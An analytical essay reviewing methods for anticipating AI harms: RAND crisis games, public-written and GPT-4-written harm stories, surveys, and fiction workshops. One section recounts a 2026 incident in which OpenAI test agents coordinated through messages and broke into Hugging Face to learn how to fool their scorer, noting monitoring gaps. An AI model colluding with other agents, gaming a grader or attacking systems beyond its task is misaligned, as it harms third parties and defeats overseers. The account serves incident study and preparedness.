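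Jobs and public trust were therefore at the centre of these games. In Robot Insurgency, the economy had come up mostly as a side effect of emergency shutdowns. It is unclear whether the new players caused this change, because RAND had also changed the scenario, and anyone who plays a game about an economic crisis will talk about the economy. The summary of results also combines both scenarios and all three groups of players. RAND could test whether business people and campaigners notice different gaps from officials by giving all of them the same scenario and comparing the gaps they list. Robot Insurgency would be a good choice, because so many of its unanswered questions were about private companies.

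### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. In each problem, an agent has to break into software and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some problems were impossible by mistake, and agents given one of these often began to look for a way to cheat. In the process, they discovered they could leave messages for one another on an internal system.

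METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it after spending six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. They divided the work among themselves, and one agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some ended their own tests so the rest could learn how the scoring worked. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11.

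METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, they had already worked out how to produce a flag for any problem, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

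The researchers left much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says the removals did not matter to its conclusions except in cases noted in the text. The finding about motive relies heavily on the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which may not reflect why a model acts. But those agents' messages support the finding, since by July 10 most of the messages were about ways to trick the scorer.

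Finding the source took several more days. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but said it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On July 20, an internal alert from the day before led OpenAI to evidence implicating its own agents. That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still referred to "the attacker's agents." OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21.

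### How well the game matched

RAND's script was right that attribution would be a problem. Its imaginary government needs a week to identify the attacker, and OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the attack, though the similarity means little. The facts emerged in a different order, however. The players in Robot Insurgency did not learn until the second turn that AI agents were responsible. Hugging Face knew this when it made its first announcement, but did not yet know who was running them.

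The answer came from OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems. RAND's players had said that the government would need information from the owners of the networks under attack, but in July the company that had built the agents held the decisive information. This suggests a question missing from RAND's list: when somebody reports an attack by unidentified AI agents, who can require every AI developer to check whether the agents are its own? OpenAI checked because an alarm went off, and a company with weaker monitoring might not have found out for months.

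The game also covered the possibility that many agents might attack at once, but not how they would come together. In RAND's scenario, the agents have already spread around the world when the committee hears about them, and the players spent much of their discussion on a single rogue agent whose motives somebody might learn to understand. OpenAI's agents started out separately, found one another and organised themselves within days. It is hard to say which agent officials should have approached if they had wanted to negotiate.

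The players wanted to distinguish an accident from an attack, which would also have been hard in this case because the break-in was partly both. OpenAI had not intended it, but the agents joined in even though, as METR found, they recognised that it went beyond their assigned task.

The game's largest omission was the origin of the attack. The players suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and the script gave them no reason to consider an American company that was running a test and had not noticed what its agents were doing. The script also included nothing like the agents' motive, which was to pass an exam. A committee trying to work out what the agents wanted would probably have thought of money, sabotage or power first.

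Some people had foreseen this gap, and researchers had been writing about the risks of internal deployment since at least early 2025. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on June 27. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, but the company had not applied them to its own tests. OpenAI's gap in containment therefore looks more like a failure to commit resources than a failure to foresee the problem.

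The break-in does not show that RAND's method works. RAND had nine scenarios in use within about a year, covering economic disruption, cyberattacks, rogue agents and international crises, so some later event was likely to resemble one of them. The prediction was also not unusual, since Hugging Face said the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". The resemblance is only partial, because the agents broke into a company's servers but did not seize any robots, water systems or power plants. Of the seven capabilities in the table, only the rapid analysis of AI systems would clearly have helped in July.

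The details surprised even specialists. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the three investigators, calls the episode "an absolutely wild incident". An attack by AI agents was easy to foresee in general terms, but its origin and motive were not, and those were what people at OpenAI would have needed to know in June. A fairer retrospective would check every scenario in the series on a date fixed in advance.

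### A thirty-year-old script

AI companies now rehearse catastrophes as well. In October 2026 Axios reported that companies including OpenAI expected a major AI disaster within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water, and were preparing for the day after. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) responded that cybersecurity policy has repeated the same story for thirty years: catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the disaster unless fear prompts it to act sooner. Journalists then report the exercise as evidence of the threat.

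*The Day After* was a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND named a planning method after it in the early 1990s and used the method for a series of games about cyberattacks. In a 1996 game, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson points out that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

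The Iranian example is a good story but weak evidence against RAND's method, because a critic can find a failed scenario in thirty years of games as easily as a supporter can find a successful one. It no more refutes the method than the break-in validates it. Lawson's argument about motives is stronger. A company that warns Congress of a coming disaster may be promoting policies that suit it, much as a security firm's threat reports can also serve as advertising.

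That argument applies less directly to RAND, which doesn't sell AI. But donors to the Robot Insurgency work included Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who fund other work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says its donors don't influence its findings.

However, Lawson's description of the plot fits RAND's game fairly well. The game opens with a mass attack on water and power, and players in two of the four runs worried about how the public would react. RAND assumes throughout the series that Washington will mostly deal with AGI after something has gone wrong. A dramatic plot also affects which gaps players find. With rogue machines taking over factories, players discussed electromagnetic weapons and had little reason to ask whether the on-call staff at an AI company would stop a suspicious test. A less dramatic script might have been more useful, such as one in which an intruder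 breaks into a medium-sized technology company, nobody is hurt, and the culprit turns out to be an experiment at another American company. The committee would first have to work out whether the incident was within its remit.

Girven describes the purpose of the games as "not prediction but preparedness". On this view, a script doesn't have to come true as long as it makes people practise a decision they may have to take in a hurry. Players in Robot Insurgency, for example, have to weigh conflicting responses. If the July attack had hit a power grid, officials might have spent nine days knowing that AI agents were responsible but not who was running them, while the public demanded retaliation. Someone who had played the game might have been slower to blame China. Lawson accepts that contingency plans are important even though nobody knows what will happen.

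Rehearsing a crisis plausibly helps officials make better decisions later, but the Robot Insurgency report doesn't test this. Smith and colleagues recorded what players said during the exercise and didn't measure their later decisions. RAND could test it by giving a new simulated crisis to officials who have played before and to similar officials who haven't, then asking people who don't know which group is which to judge their decisions. RAND has completed hundreds of games, so it should have enough former players.

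### Have any of the gaps closed?

Forlini reports that OpenAI now monitors its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely and is working to keep models under test isolated from the internet. It has also introduced faster ways to stop a dangerous test. These measures address the right problem, but the evidence for them is OpenAI's own account. Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the outside investigation did not cover the planned remedies or the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. OpenAI was also responding to a real break-in, so the changes are not evidence that a game led anyone to act.

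The outside investigation partly filled one gap on RAND's list. Some players wanted a way for the government to draw on AI companies' expertise and analyse a dangerous system quickly. METR and Redwood showed that outsiders can learn a lot about agents' behaviour and apparent motives in a few days if a company opens its records. But they began work on July 29, eight days after OpenAI took responsibility, and published their findings four weeks later. They also needed an invitation. A committee in a crisis could not count on getting one, and would want answers within hours.

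The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of incidents at the major companies. If companies agreed, investigators would at least have records to start from the next time somebody reports an attack by unknown agents.

Gaps that only governments can close are harder to check. A back channel to China or a plan for disconnecting power stations may be secret, and may have existed before RAND's players asked for it. RAND could still bring back some of the same officials each year, show them the 2025 list and ask whether they could now use each item. The officials could answer yes or no without revealing the plans.

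## Scenarios written by the public and by language models

Every player in RAND's Robot Insurgency games was an analyst or a current or former official. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) instead asked members of the public in the European Union to write short stories about how generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, might harm the news. They hoped that news readers, writers and software developers would notice harms that experts' lists leave out.

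### 119 stories about the news

The researchers collected 156 stories in August and September 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A third of the writers took part as news consumers. Another third had worked in journalism, marketing, communications or creative writing, and the rest worked in information technology.

The instructions were to write about 300 words of fiction set five years ahead in the writer's own society. Each story needed a setting, characters and a plot in which generative AI creates "risks or negative impacts" for the news environment. Writers had to draw on their own experience and choose a main character from their own group. The survey software blocked pasting to discourage people from submitting chatbot-written stories.

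Kieslich and colleagues then narrowed the set to 119 stories. They discarded 20 that were off topic and 17 that showed at least two of four warning signs of AI writing or carelessness, such as taking under 20 minutes or scoring 50% or more on an AI detector.

To code the stories, two of the three researchers separately read 30 of them, labelled each harm they found and merged their labels into one scheme. One of the two then coded the other 89, adding labels for new harms, and all three reviewed the result. They ended with 50 kinds of harm in ten themes: well-being, labour, autonomy, legal rights, media quality, security, trustworthiness, politics, social cohesion and education. Since one person coded most of the stories, another reader might well have divided the harms differently.

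Expert lists of harms from language models and image generators focused on harm to consumers and society. The stories also covered the economic pressure on people who produce the news and the moral compromises they make because of it. In one, Alejandro, a journalist, knows that an AI tool may be unreliable and has to choose between using it and doing slower research himself.

This is a fairly modest addition, because one expert exercise the researchers cite had already listed labour as a subject. The stories mainly supplied a motive. An official who sees "inaccurate output" on a list of harms will probably ask the developer for a more accurate model, but after reading about Alejandro, the official might also ask what happens to a reporter who refuses to use the tool.

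News consumers wrote most about well-being, content creators about the quality of journalism, and technology workers about security. Some of these differences arose because the writers were told to write about a character like themselves. Others seem to come from the writers' circumstances, since some Polish writers brought in Russia's war against Ukraine.

No story mentioned the environmental harm caused by AI, which several expert lists include. That doesn't prove the writers were unaware of it, because the task directed them to the news. The writers were mostly white and well educated, so the study included non-experts but not a very broad range of them.

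The year before Sewell Setzer's death, a few of the stories described addiction to AI-powered media, and some mentioned suicide after generative AI had damaged a character's mental health. But the paper's examples involve fake images and social media apps rather than the neglected question of attachment to a chatbot.

### Testing a law by rewriting the story

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, used the 50 harms to test part of the EU's AI Act. They chose Article 50, which requires companies to mark AI-generated content and to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text. The test had four steps:

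1. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote three stories about each harm, all set in the United States in 2029. The instructions told it not to solve the problem or comment on it.
2. The researchers gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50 and told it to rewrite each story as if the law were in force.
3. Two researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harm. GPT-4 had managed this for 39 of the 50 harms, which left 117 pairs of stories.
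4. Each of 234 Americans read three pairs and rated both versions from 1 to 5 for severity, plausibility, the number of people affected and how specific the harm was to vulnerable groups. Six people rated each pair, three of them starting with the rewritten version.

The drop in a rating between the two versions is the law's perceived effect. These are the averages for severity:

| Theme | Without the law | With the law | Change |
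|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rights (copyright only) | 3.78 | 2.89 | −0.89 |
| Autonomy | 3.78 | 3.06 | −0.72 |
| Labour | 3.83 | 3.20 | −0.63 |
| Politics | 4.08 | 3.53 | −0.56 |
| Well-being | 3.94 | 3.50 | −0.44 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.44 | 3.09 | −0.36 |
| Media quality | 3.59 | 3.25 | −0.34 |
| Security | 3.67 | 3.56 | −0.11 |
| Social cohesion | 3.33 | 3.28 | −0.06 |
| Education | 3.42 | 3.37 | −0.05 |

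Of the ten drops, only the first seven were statistically significant. Raters also thought that fewer people would suffer from the harms to labour, media quality and trust. They saw political harms and harms to well-being as less specific to vulnerable groups once the law applied. Plausibility hardly changed from its average of 3.94.

One harm, media fatigue (people turning away from the news), may have become worse. Its severity rose by 0.22, perhaps because labels give readers one more thing to process. But the rise is based on three pairs of stories and could easily be chance.

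Barnett and colleagues suggest using such results for brainstorming, before anyone pays for a pilot scheme. An official could infer from the table that labelling might need a companion measure to address hacking or polarisation. That seems reasonable, as long as the official remembers what the raters were judging.

### What the ratings measure

The ratings measure what readers thought of two stories, since nobody observed the law in practice. GPT-4 generated the law's effects, and the raters judged the world described in the text.

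In one pair of scenarios, the original describes an AI news generator that invents a scandal and drives a candidate out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article is tagged "AI-generated" and the public pays attention to human fact-checkers. Raters will probably find the second version less severe because, in GPT-4's rewrite, people read the label.

The human writers of 2023 had been less sure. Kieslich and colleagues asked them about an earlier draft of the same rule, and between 34% and 44% of each group expected it to be highly effective. But 29% of the content creators expected no effect, as did 18% of the technology workers and 15% of the news consumers. Some compared the labels to warnings on cigarette packets, which people get used to. Others pointed out that anyone spreading lies on purpose would ignore the rule. Officials might learn more from these objections than from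 the average change in severity, because they could check each one.

GPT-4 also seems to have misread the law in the example that the paper prints in full. A newsroom AI called ODYSSEY reports record-low unemployment while the heroine's brother can't find work. In the rewritten version, she trusts articles tagged "AI-generated" because she thinks the tag means an editor has reviewed them. But the legal text given to GPT-4 exempts AI-written articles from labeling if a person has reviewed them and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The researchers had checked the stories for the intended harm, which would not catch a legal mistake. They do recommend that policy experts check whether the described effects are plausible.

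Two features of the design make the table harder to interpret. The largest drop, for legal rights, comes from only three pairs of stories, all about copyright. There was also no control version, and GPT-4 may soften any story it retells. The researchers could test this by having it rewrite the same stories under an irrelevant law, such as one on parking.

### The harms GPT-4 left out

Before the main experiment, Barnett and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the names of the ten themes and had it write ten stories about each. The stories covered a narrow range of topics. Nine of the ten stories about well-being involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. Most of the stories about education had pupils learning about fake news, and none concerned literacy. GPT-4 covered far more once the researchers gave it the 50 specific harms, which they had only because people had written stories the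 year before.

Even then GPT-4 failed on 11 harms, including discrimination, damage to reputation and physical harm. When the researchers asked for physical harm, it wrote about anxiety and paranoia. They suspect that the model's safety training kept it from writing about discrimination. GPT-4 returned to the subjects that people already discuss most, much as Copilot did when researchers asked it for early signs of disease outbreaks.

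Suggestions that specialists already know can still help people who haven't considered the question. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who create applications by writing instructions for a language model. The tool shows them news reports of related incidents and possible harms suggested by a model, which they can edit. In an early study, none of the six participants without expertise in responsible AI said that they usually considered harms while writing such instructions. In a later study of 42 people, participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool.

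The results in the table and the list of 11 failures come from the version of GPT-4 Turbo available in February 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, and a current one might write convincingly about all 50 harms and read Article 50 correctly. Repeating the experiment would be cheap, since the raters' pay came to about $760. Until someone compares new stories with the old ones, it would be unwise to assume that current models have the same gaps. A model that writes better would still not solve the problem of perceived effects, and might make it worse by describing an ineffective law more persuasively.

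### Who should act

A follow-up, *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), asked members of the public who should prevent these harms and how. The researchers chose ten harms using the earlier ratings, with extra weight on severity. One researcher, a policy expert, then replaced three with harms that seemed more open to regulation.

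Forty Americans read GPT-4's original stories about these harms. For each story, they could name up to four people or organisations and say what each should do. The researchers merged similar answers into 228 proposals. A second group of 86 people then rated their agreement with each proposal from 1 to 7 and its priority as low, medium or high.

The two groups emphasised different actors:

| Actor | Share of all proposals | Share of the top five priorities for each harm |
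|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

Fact-checking was the most common proposal and the one most often given high priority. Bans and strict limits on AI often ranked near the bottom, which Barnett and colleagues attribute partly to American attitudes to regulation. They suggest repeating the study in Europe.

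The participants' most useful additions involve schools and unions. They wanted schools to teach people about AI's harms and unions to secure fair treatment for workers whom AI replaces. The AI Act mostly assigns duties to companies that develop or deploy AI, and a lawyer looking for gaps in it would tend to ask whether those duties are strong enough. The participants' ideas are hardly new, but they may be sidelined because they belong to ministries that don't write AI laws.

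The two-stage design also preserved rare ideas. Only one proposal said that technology companies should get users' consent before training personalisation systems on their data, but the second group still rated it, with an average agreement of 6.24 out of 7. In the Delphi format that GO-Science recommends, an idea with one supporter would probably have dropped out before the scoring.

The researchers removed proposals that could not be implemented through policy, including one for families and friends to step in when somebody becomes addicted to AI-generated content. This was sensible in a study meant for policymakers, but it left out the people most likely to notice the problem first. A ministry might have turned the proposal into a question about what help a worried parent can get.

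Among the surviving proposals, Barnett and colleagues considered calls for more fact-checkers or automated fact-checking implausible because of limited resources or technology. In others, participants wanted the government to punish people who spread false information, which the researchers warn could lead to mass censorship. They used GPT-4o to turn the results into one-page fact sheets, which one of the researchers helped design, but did not test the sheets on policymakers. Only 40 people made proposals and 86 rated them, so the percentages should not be taken as American public opinion.

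### What 960 people expected to go wrong

For a larger survey from Carnegie Mellon University, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short scenarios themselves instead of using AI-written stories. The scenarios were about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, and many were based on reported incidents. Two scenarios illustrated each of 12 kinds of failure, from false statements to malicious use.

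Eight experts, most of them graduate students, checked the 24 scenarios. Four experts reviewed each scenario, and at least three of the four agreed with the researchers' explanation for 21 of them. Because the experts did not take the survey, the study compares the public's answers with a list of failures drawn from incident reports, not with what experts would have anticipated.

The researchers surveyed 960 Americans, nearly all of them in August 2025. Each person saw one scenario. Half read only what somebody wanted from the chatbot, then described something that could go wrong and a possible consequence. The other half also read what went wrong, then judged how likely it was and named a consequence.

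In the first half, 27.8% of answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned false statements. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, the way developers collect and use data, or developers' failure to explain what a system can't do. Li and colleagues conclude that people recognize the faults they can see in an answer but often miss causes in how companies build and release the system.

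Comparing the two halves gives some support for this. Between 18 and 21 people answered each version of a scenario, and these are the consequences they named most often:

| Request to the chatbot | Named after reading only the request | What went wrong | Named after reading what went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about a public figure for a college paper | Trouble at college (12) | False information | Trouble at college (16) |
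| Advice on a dispute about a fence | Legal trouble (14) | An invented law | Legal trouble (17) |
| Nearby places to have fun | Wasted time (8) | A real person's name and contact details | Exposure of private information (10) |
| Research on a current event | Trouble at college (11) | Long extracts from a paid-for news article | Loss of money (8) |
| Proofreading an article about a female chief executive | Trouble at work (7) | Every "she" changed to "he" | Stereotyping (6) |

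In the first two rows, people anticipated the consequence without having read about the failure. In the last three, which concern the data behind the model, the answers changed. The common answers from the two halves did not overlap in any of the survey's five scenarios about data, but they did in most of the other scenarios.

But "missed" may be too strong a word, because the survey asked only for something that could go wrong. A person who knew about both false statements and privacy might have mentioned only the first. And hardly anyone, expert or not, would guess that a request for something fun to do could produce a stranger's phone number. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the user, which may explain why few people thought of malicious use. A fairer test would ask each person for five possible failures and give the same task to experts.

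People in the second half mostly found the failures believable. Everyone who read the scenario in which classmates used the chatbot to write their essays called it very likely. They generally considered misuse by people more likely than faults in the system, even though people in the first half rarely brought up malicious use on their own. This suggests that showing people a specific failure can draw out knowledge that an open question doesn't.

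The sample probably exaggerates the gap concerning data because it included few people who don't use generative AI. Among participants, 93% had used generative AI and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults who had used ChatGPT in a Pew survey from the same year. The 63 non-users raised data collection more often than the users did, and one called the technology "built on the theft of intellectual properties".

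### Where the public adds to experts, and where it doesn't

These studies suggest that members of the public are most useful for describing what happens around an AI system. They wrote about a reporter's fear of losing work, doubted that readers would notice a label, and thought of schools and unions. Experts may know all this too, but they have little reason to write it down when listing technical faults.

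The public is less reliable on causes that aren't visible in a chat window, such as where the training data came from. Like experts, the public is also drawn to prominent subjects. All three groups in the 2023 study wrote about disinformation and job losses, which were already in the news.

People can also start to raise a neglected issue once it becomes prominent. The environment was absent from every story in 2023, but 11.6% of participants in the 2025 survey raised it when they explained their opinion of AI's impact. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so this is only weak evidence of a change. Li and colleagues had left AI's use of resources out of their scenarios because it rarely shows up in a single conversation, but participants still raised the environment in response to an earlier, open-ended question.

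The gaps can grow when one study supplies the material for the next. People wrote about discrimination in 2023, but GPT-4 could not do so in 2024, so the researchers dropped the topic. Participants in 2025 therefore read no stories about it and had no chance to propose who should prevent it. The closest subject left was bias and lack of diversity in news coverage. Someone who read only the 2025 proposals might think that discrimination didn't worry the participants. Researchers could avoid this by asking people to write the missing stories themselves.

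The choice of participants matters just as much for identifying emotional dependence on chatbots. None of the 24 scenarios in the Carnegie Mellon survey deals with it. One participant mentioned using "chatbots as companions and for emotional support", but as a reason for thinking well of AI, and said that AI had cured psychological problems. A survey of mostly satisfied users is a poor way to find a harm that can feel like help to the person affected, even if that claim is true and many users benefit in the same way. Parents, teachers and doctors would probably have more to report.

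## Fiction workshops that put AI rules under pressure

When GPT-4 rewrote a story to include the EU's labelling rule, it had the public notice the label and turn to fact-checkers. A real propagandist would look for a way round the rule. In *adversarial futuring*, a workshop method from design researchers in Sydney, participants do the same. *Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation* (Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the method at Automotive UI 2025, a conference on how people interact with vehicles.

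Twelve people took part for about two hours, in two groups. All were researchers in human-computer interaction who work on automated vehicles. The workshop had five steps:

1. Each group drew a card with a vehicle's job and another with its relationship to a person, such as "sidekick" or "betrayer", and wrote a story around them.
2. A third card named an area of policy, such as privacy. The group discussed what could go wrong in the story and chose one problem.
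3. The group split into policy makers, who wrote a rule to deal with the problem, and designers, who invented a feature for the vehicle.
4. Each side attacked the other's proposal. The designers looked for a feature that obeyed the rule but caused new harm, while the policy makers looked for a rule that seemed to address the problem but undermined the feature.
5. Each side revised its own proposal, and the group discussed what had changed.

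The fourth step adds something RAND's committee games lacked, an opponent who can make an unexpected move.

### The boy and the street cleaner

One group drew "family member" and "street-cleaning vehicle". It wrote about Bob, a seven-year-old nicknamed Bubbles, whom a self-driving street cleaner has adopted. The group worried that an argument between them could turn dangerous, because the vehicle is much stronger than the boy and has a parent's authority. The two sides then made these moves:

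| Round | The policy makers' rule | The designers' feature |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A subsidy for manufacturers whose vehicles have little conflict with people | A "Calm Down Mode", a remote judge if the argument continues, and a talk about it after the journey |
| Attack by the other side | A button that lets people switch off the recording used to detect conflict | A requirement to start Calm Down Mode early, and a very large council as the judge |
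| Response | Government-developed software in every vehicle to detect conflict | A "Blackout Mode" that lets people erase the record of a conflict |

The policy makers had tried to make their rule precise by defining conflict as disagreements or fights that harm a person physically or psychologically, and by giving the assessment to an independent board of medical professionals. The designers' button complied with the rule, but it let anyone switch off the recording before an argument, and the board would never find out. The rule rewarded low conflict without specifying who controlled the evidence. Manufacturers would have had a good reason to fit the button, since fewer recordings would probably mean a larger subsidy.

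The revised rule closed that gap by putting the government's software in every vehicle, which raised new questions about consent and state surveillance. The workshop had only one round of attacks, so the designers could not attack this version.

The policy makers objected that calming people down too early could leave them passive-aggressive, and that a large council would decide too slowly to help. The designers responded with Blackout Mode, which gives people the last word over the machine but also lets them rewrite the history of the relationship and delete evidence of their arguments. The other half of the group was at the opposite extreme and wanted the state to monitor every argument.

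Regulators would recognise this problem outside the story. California's and New York's laws on companies' internal use of AI have a similar weakness, because the authorities get summaries of risk but not the data behind them. The workshop therefore found a known kind of loophole, but the group needed less than an afternoon to find it.

The second group's story was about Joey, a corrupt 64-year-old police officer who delays his patrol car's software updates to hide that he takes bribes. The policy makers proposed that only officers who had passed a test could operate such cars. The designers added a hand scanner, which would confirm that Joey was authorised but would not show how he behaved after the test. The policy makers also required a constant network connection, which could have kept the cars out of rural areas with poor coverage.

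### What the trial measured

Yu and colleagues recorded the discussions and collected everything the groups wrote. The first author sorted the material into themes and refined them with the other authors. The team didn't count the gaps or ask another group to examine the same rules without a story, so the trial can't show whether the fiction helped. Any policy makers who took part were policy makers in name only. An actual regulator might have asked who would pay for the medical board.

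The researchers mainly conclude that the proposals moved harm around instead of removing it, for example from a family argument to government surveillance. Regulation may often do this. But the designers had instructions to create new harm while obeying the rule, so the result came partly from the exercise's design, much as the rules of Intelligence Rising encouraged races. Yu and colleagues fairly call the work preliminary.

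*The UnScripted Trip* (Yu, Berrio Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious original plan, with an expected 20 to 30 participants, including designers and industry staff, and a survey afterwards. The researchers planned to recruit through social media and their professional networks, and to ask everyone to bring an example of a self-driving vehicle from a film or other media. These choices would tend to attract people who already like the approach. The paper on the trial reports no survey results.

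### Wizards and data centres

A workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in June 2026 used fiction more loosely. The center's *AI is ‘Magic’* describes how each small group studied a fantasy world and asked who can use its magic, who governs it, what must be given up to use it, what it corrupts and what its limits are. In Brandon Sanderson's *Mistborn*, for instance, the nobility controls the supply of the metals that fuel magic. In Christopher Paolini's *Eragon*, a spell draws its energy from the caster's own body or surroundings.

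The groups wrote each person, institution, creature and rule on a sticky note and drew lines between the notes to make a map. Next, they replaced some of the magic on the map with AI and looked for stories in the result. A group working with *Mistborn* might replace the metals with computer chips and ask what happens to people whose rulers own the supply. Finally, each participant chose one idea and wrote a 200-word story.

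The Berkman Klein Center's *AI is Magic* introduces the published stories from what it calls a student workshop. According to the center, the stories moved attention away from AI's accuracy and bias and towards governance, literacy, sacrifice, inheritance and collective power. Many were about daily life and how much ordinary people can do within a system. However, the first exercise had already asked about governance and cost, and inherited power is a common theme in fantasy. The center doesn't report how many people took part or what they would have written without the wands and witch hats.

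It also did not test any rules. A participant could write a moving story about a village that gives up its electricity to an AI system and never have to say who should have prevented this. The method may suit an early stage, when people are still choosing a subject, while adversarial futuring may suit a later stage, once someone has drafted a rule.

### A professional story and an expert's answer

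Since 2016, the Future Tense Fiction series has commissioned professionals for each part of the work. A writer imagines a near future, an artist illustrates it, and an expert writes an essay on what it implies for the present. Ed Finn, who founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, explains the model in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, a 2025 essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology.

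In Andrew Liptak's story "Deficiency Agent", an AI system guides a military convoy. Parker, a support officer, questions the route, but a lieutenant who has learned to trust the system overrules him. Militants ambush the convoy and critically wound a soldier. Hours later, the survivors learn that the system had chosen the route so that somebody could clean dust off a sensor's lens.

Rondeaux replies in *The Algorithmic Fog of War* that armies buying AI pay more attention to what it can detect or recommend than to how it changes who is accountable. In the story, Parker is supposed to supervise the system but has no authority to stop it. Rondeaux wants such supervisors to have power that matches their responsibility, officers to learn when to override the machine, and commanders to recognise that enemies are getting better at fooling it. A child in the story fools the system with a wagon full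 of old phones, which it mistakes for a crowd.

The essay turns a plot into proposals that a defence ministry could consider, and it acknowledges that more authority for supervisors would slow decisions down. But nobody rewrites the story to show how the proposals could fail. For example, if Parker could stop the convoy, and did so twice for no good reason, the lieutenant might find a way to leave him behind.

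The best testimony that a story can show a specialist something new comes from the law professor Ryan Calo. In *When a Robot Kills, Is It Murder or Product Liability?*, his response to a Paolo Bacigalupi story about a robot that kills, Calo writes that the story revealed a connection in robotics law that "had never before occurred to me". He calls the question in the title a canonical one, so the new connection was something else. This is one expert's account of one story, and experts who learn nothing from a story have little reason to write about it. The magazine also chooses who responds, as Liptak mentions in *Read my new short story, "Deficiency Agent"*.

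### What a story adds

Finn recommends fiction because a writer has to decide who owns an invention, who pays for it and who repairs it. Good science fiction should therefore predict the traffic jam as well as the car. In one story on Future Tense Fiction's *All Stories* page, an actor in Mumbai licenses his likeness to politicians and businesses, then discovers that somebody is using it for repression. A lawyer reading it might ask whether a person can withdraw such permission.

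Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 45 people to three groups. The first read no story, the second read stories about a health product's benefits and harms, and the third read the stories and discussed them with AI-simulated experts. Everyone then described the product's possible benefits and harms, and two coders sorted the harms into 17 types.

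The researchers measured the spread of the answers with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers about harm type i. H is 0 if every answer concerns the same type and 4.09 if the answers are spread evenly over all 17. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same spread:

| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of types |
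|---|---|---|
| No story | 2.33 | 5.0 |
| Stories only | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| Stories and discussion | 3.70 | 13.0 |

Without a story, 79% of the answers were about health and well-being, loss of a service or benefit, or privacy. Cultural harms, political harms and violence aided by technology came up only in the discussion group.

These are large differences, but some of the new answers may have come directly from the material participants were given. A language model wrote the stories, and several of the printed examples are about an AI system that misunderstands a patient's culture. One participant said the story had drawn attention to a lack of cultural context. The discussion group also had simulated experts to suggest ideas, and no group held a discussion without a story. Most participants had technical backgrounds, the two coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44 for harms), and a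 wider range of harms doesn't necessarily include more important ones.

### What a plot leaves out

Stories need conflict, and much good regulation works to prevent it. Sci-fi Interfaces (2018), a blog about technology on screen, compared films and television series with the demands in several manifestos on AI. It found 22 of the demands on screen and 27 missing. The missing ones included explanations for decisions, a right to human review, liability law, help for disrupted labour markets and better ways to measure what AI is doing. The blog attributes the gap to building and monitoring being slow, repetitive and hard to film. Many of the missing demands resemble a regulator's duties, though the survey is old and covers only film and television.

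Adversarial futuring partly corrects for this, because its policy makers have to write a procedure even if it is dull. The borrowed plots are harder to avoid. Yu and colleagues took their relationship and vehicle cards from a review of films, and a group that draws "betrayer" and "law enforcement car" already has most of its story. Such a group can miss accidents that involve no betrayal, such as a car blocking an ambulance because of a mapping error.

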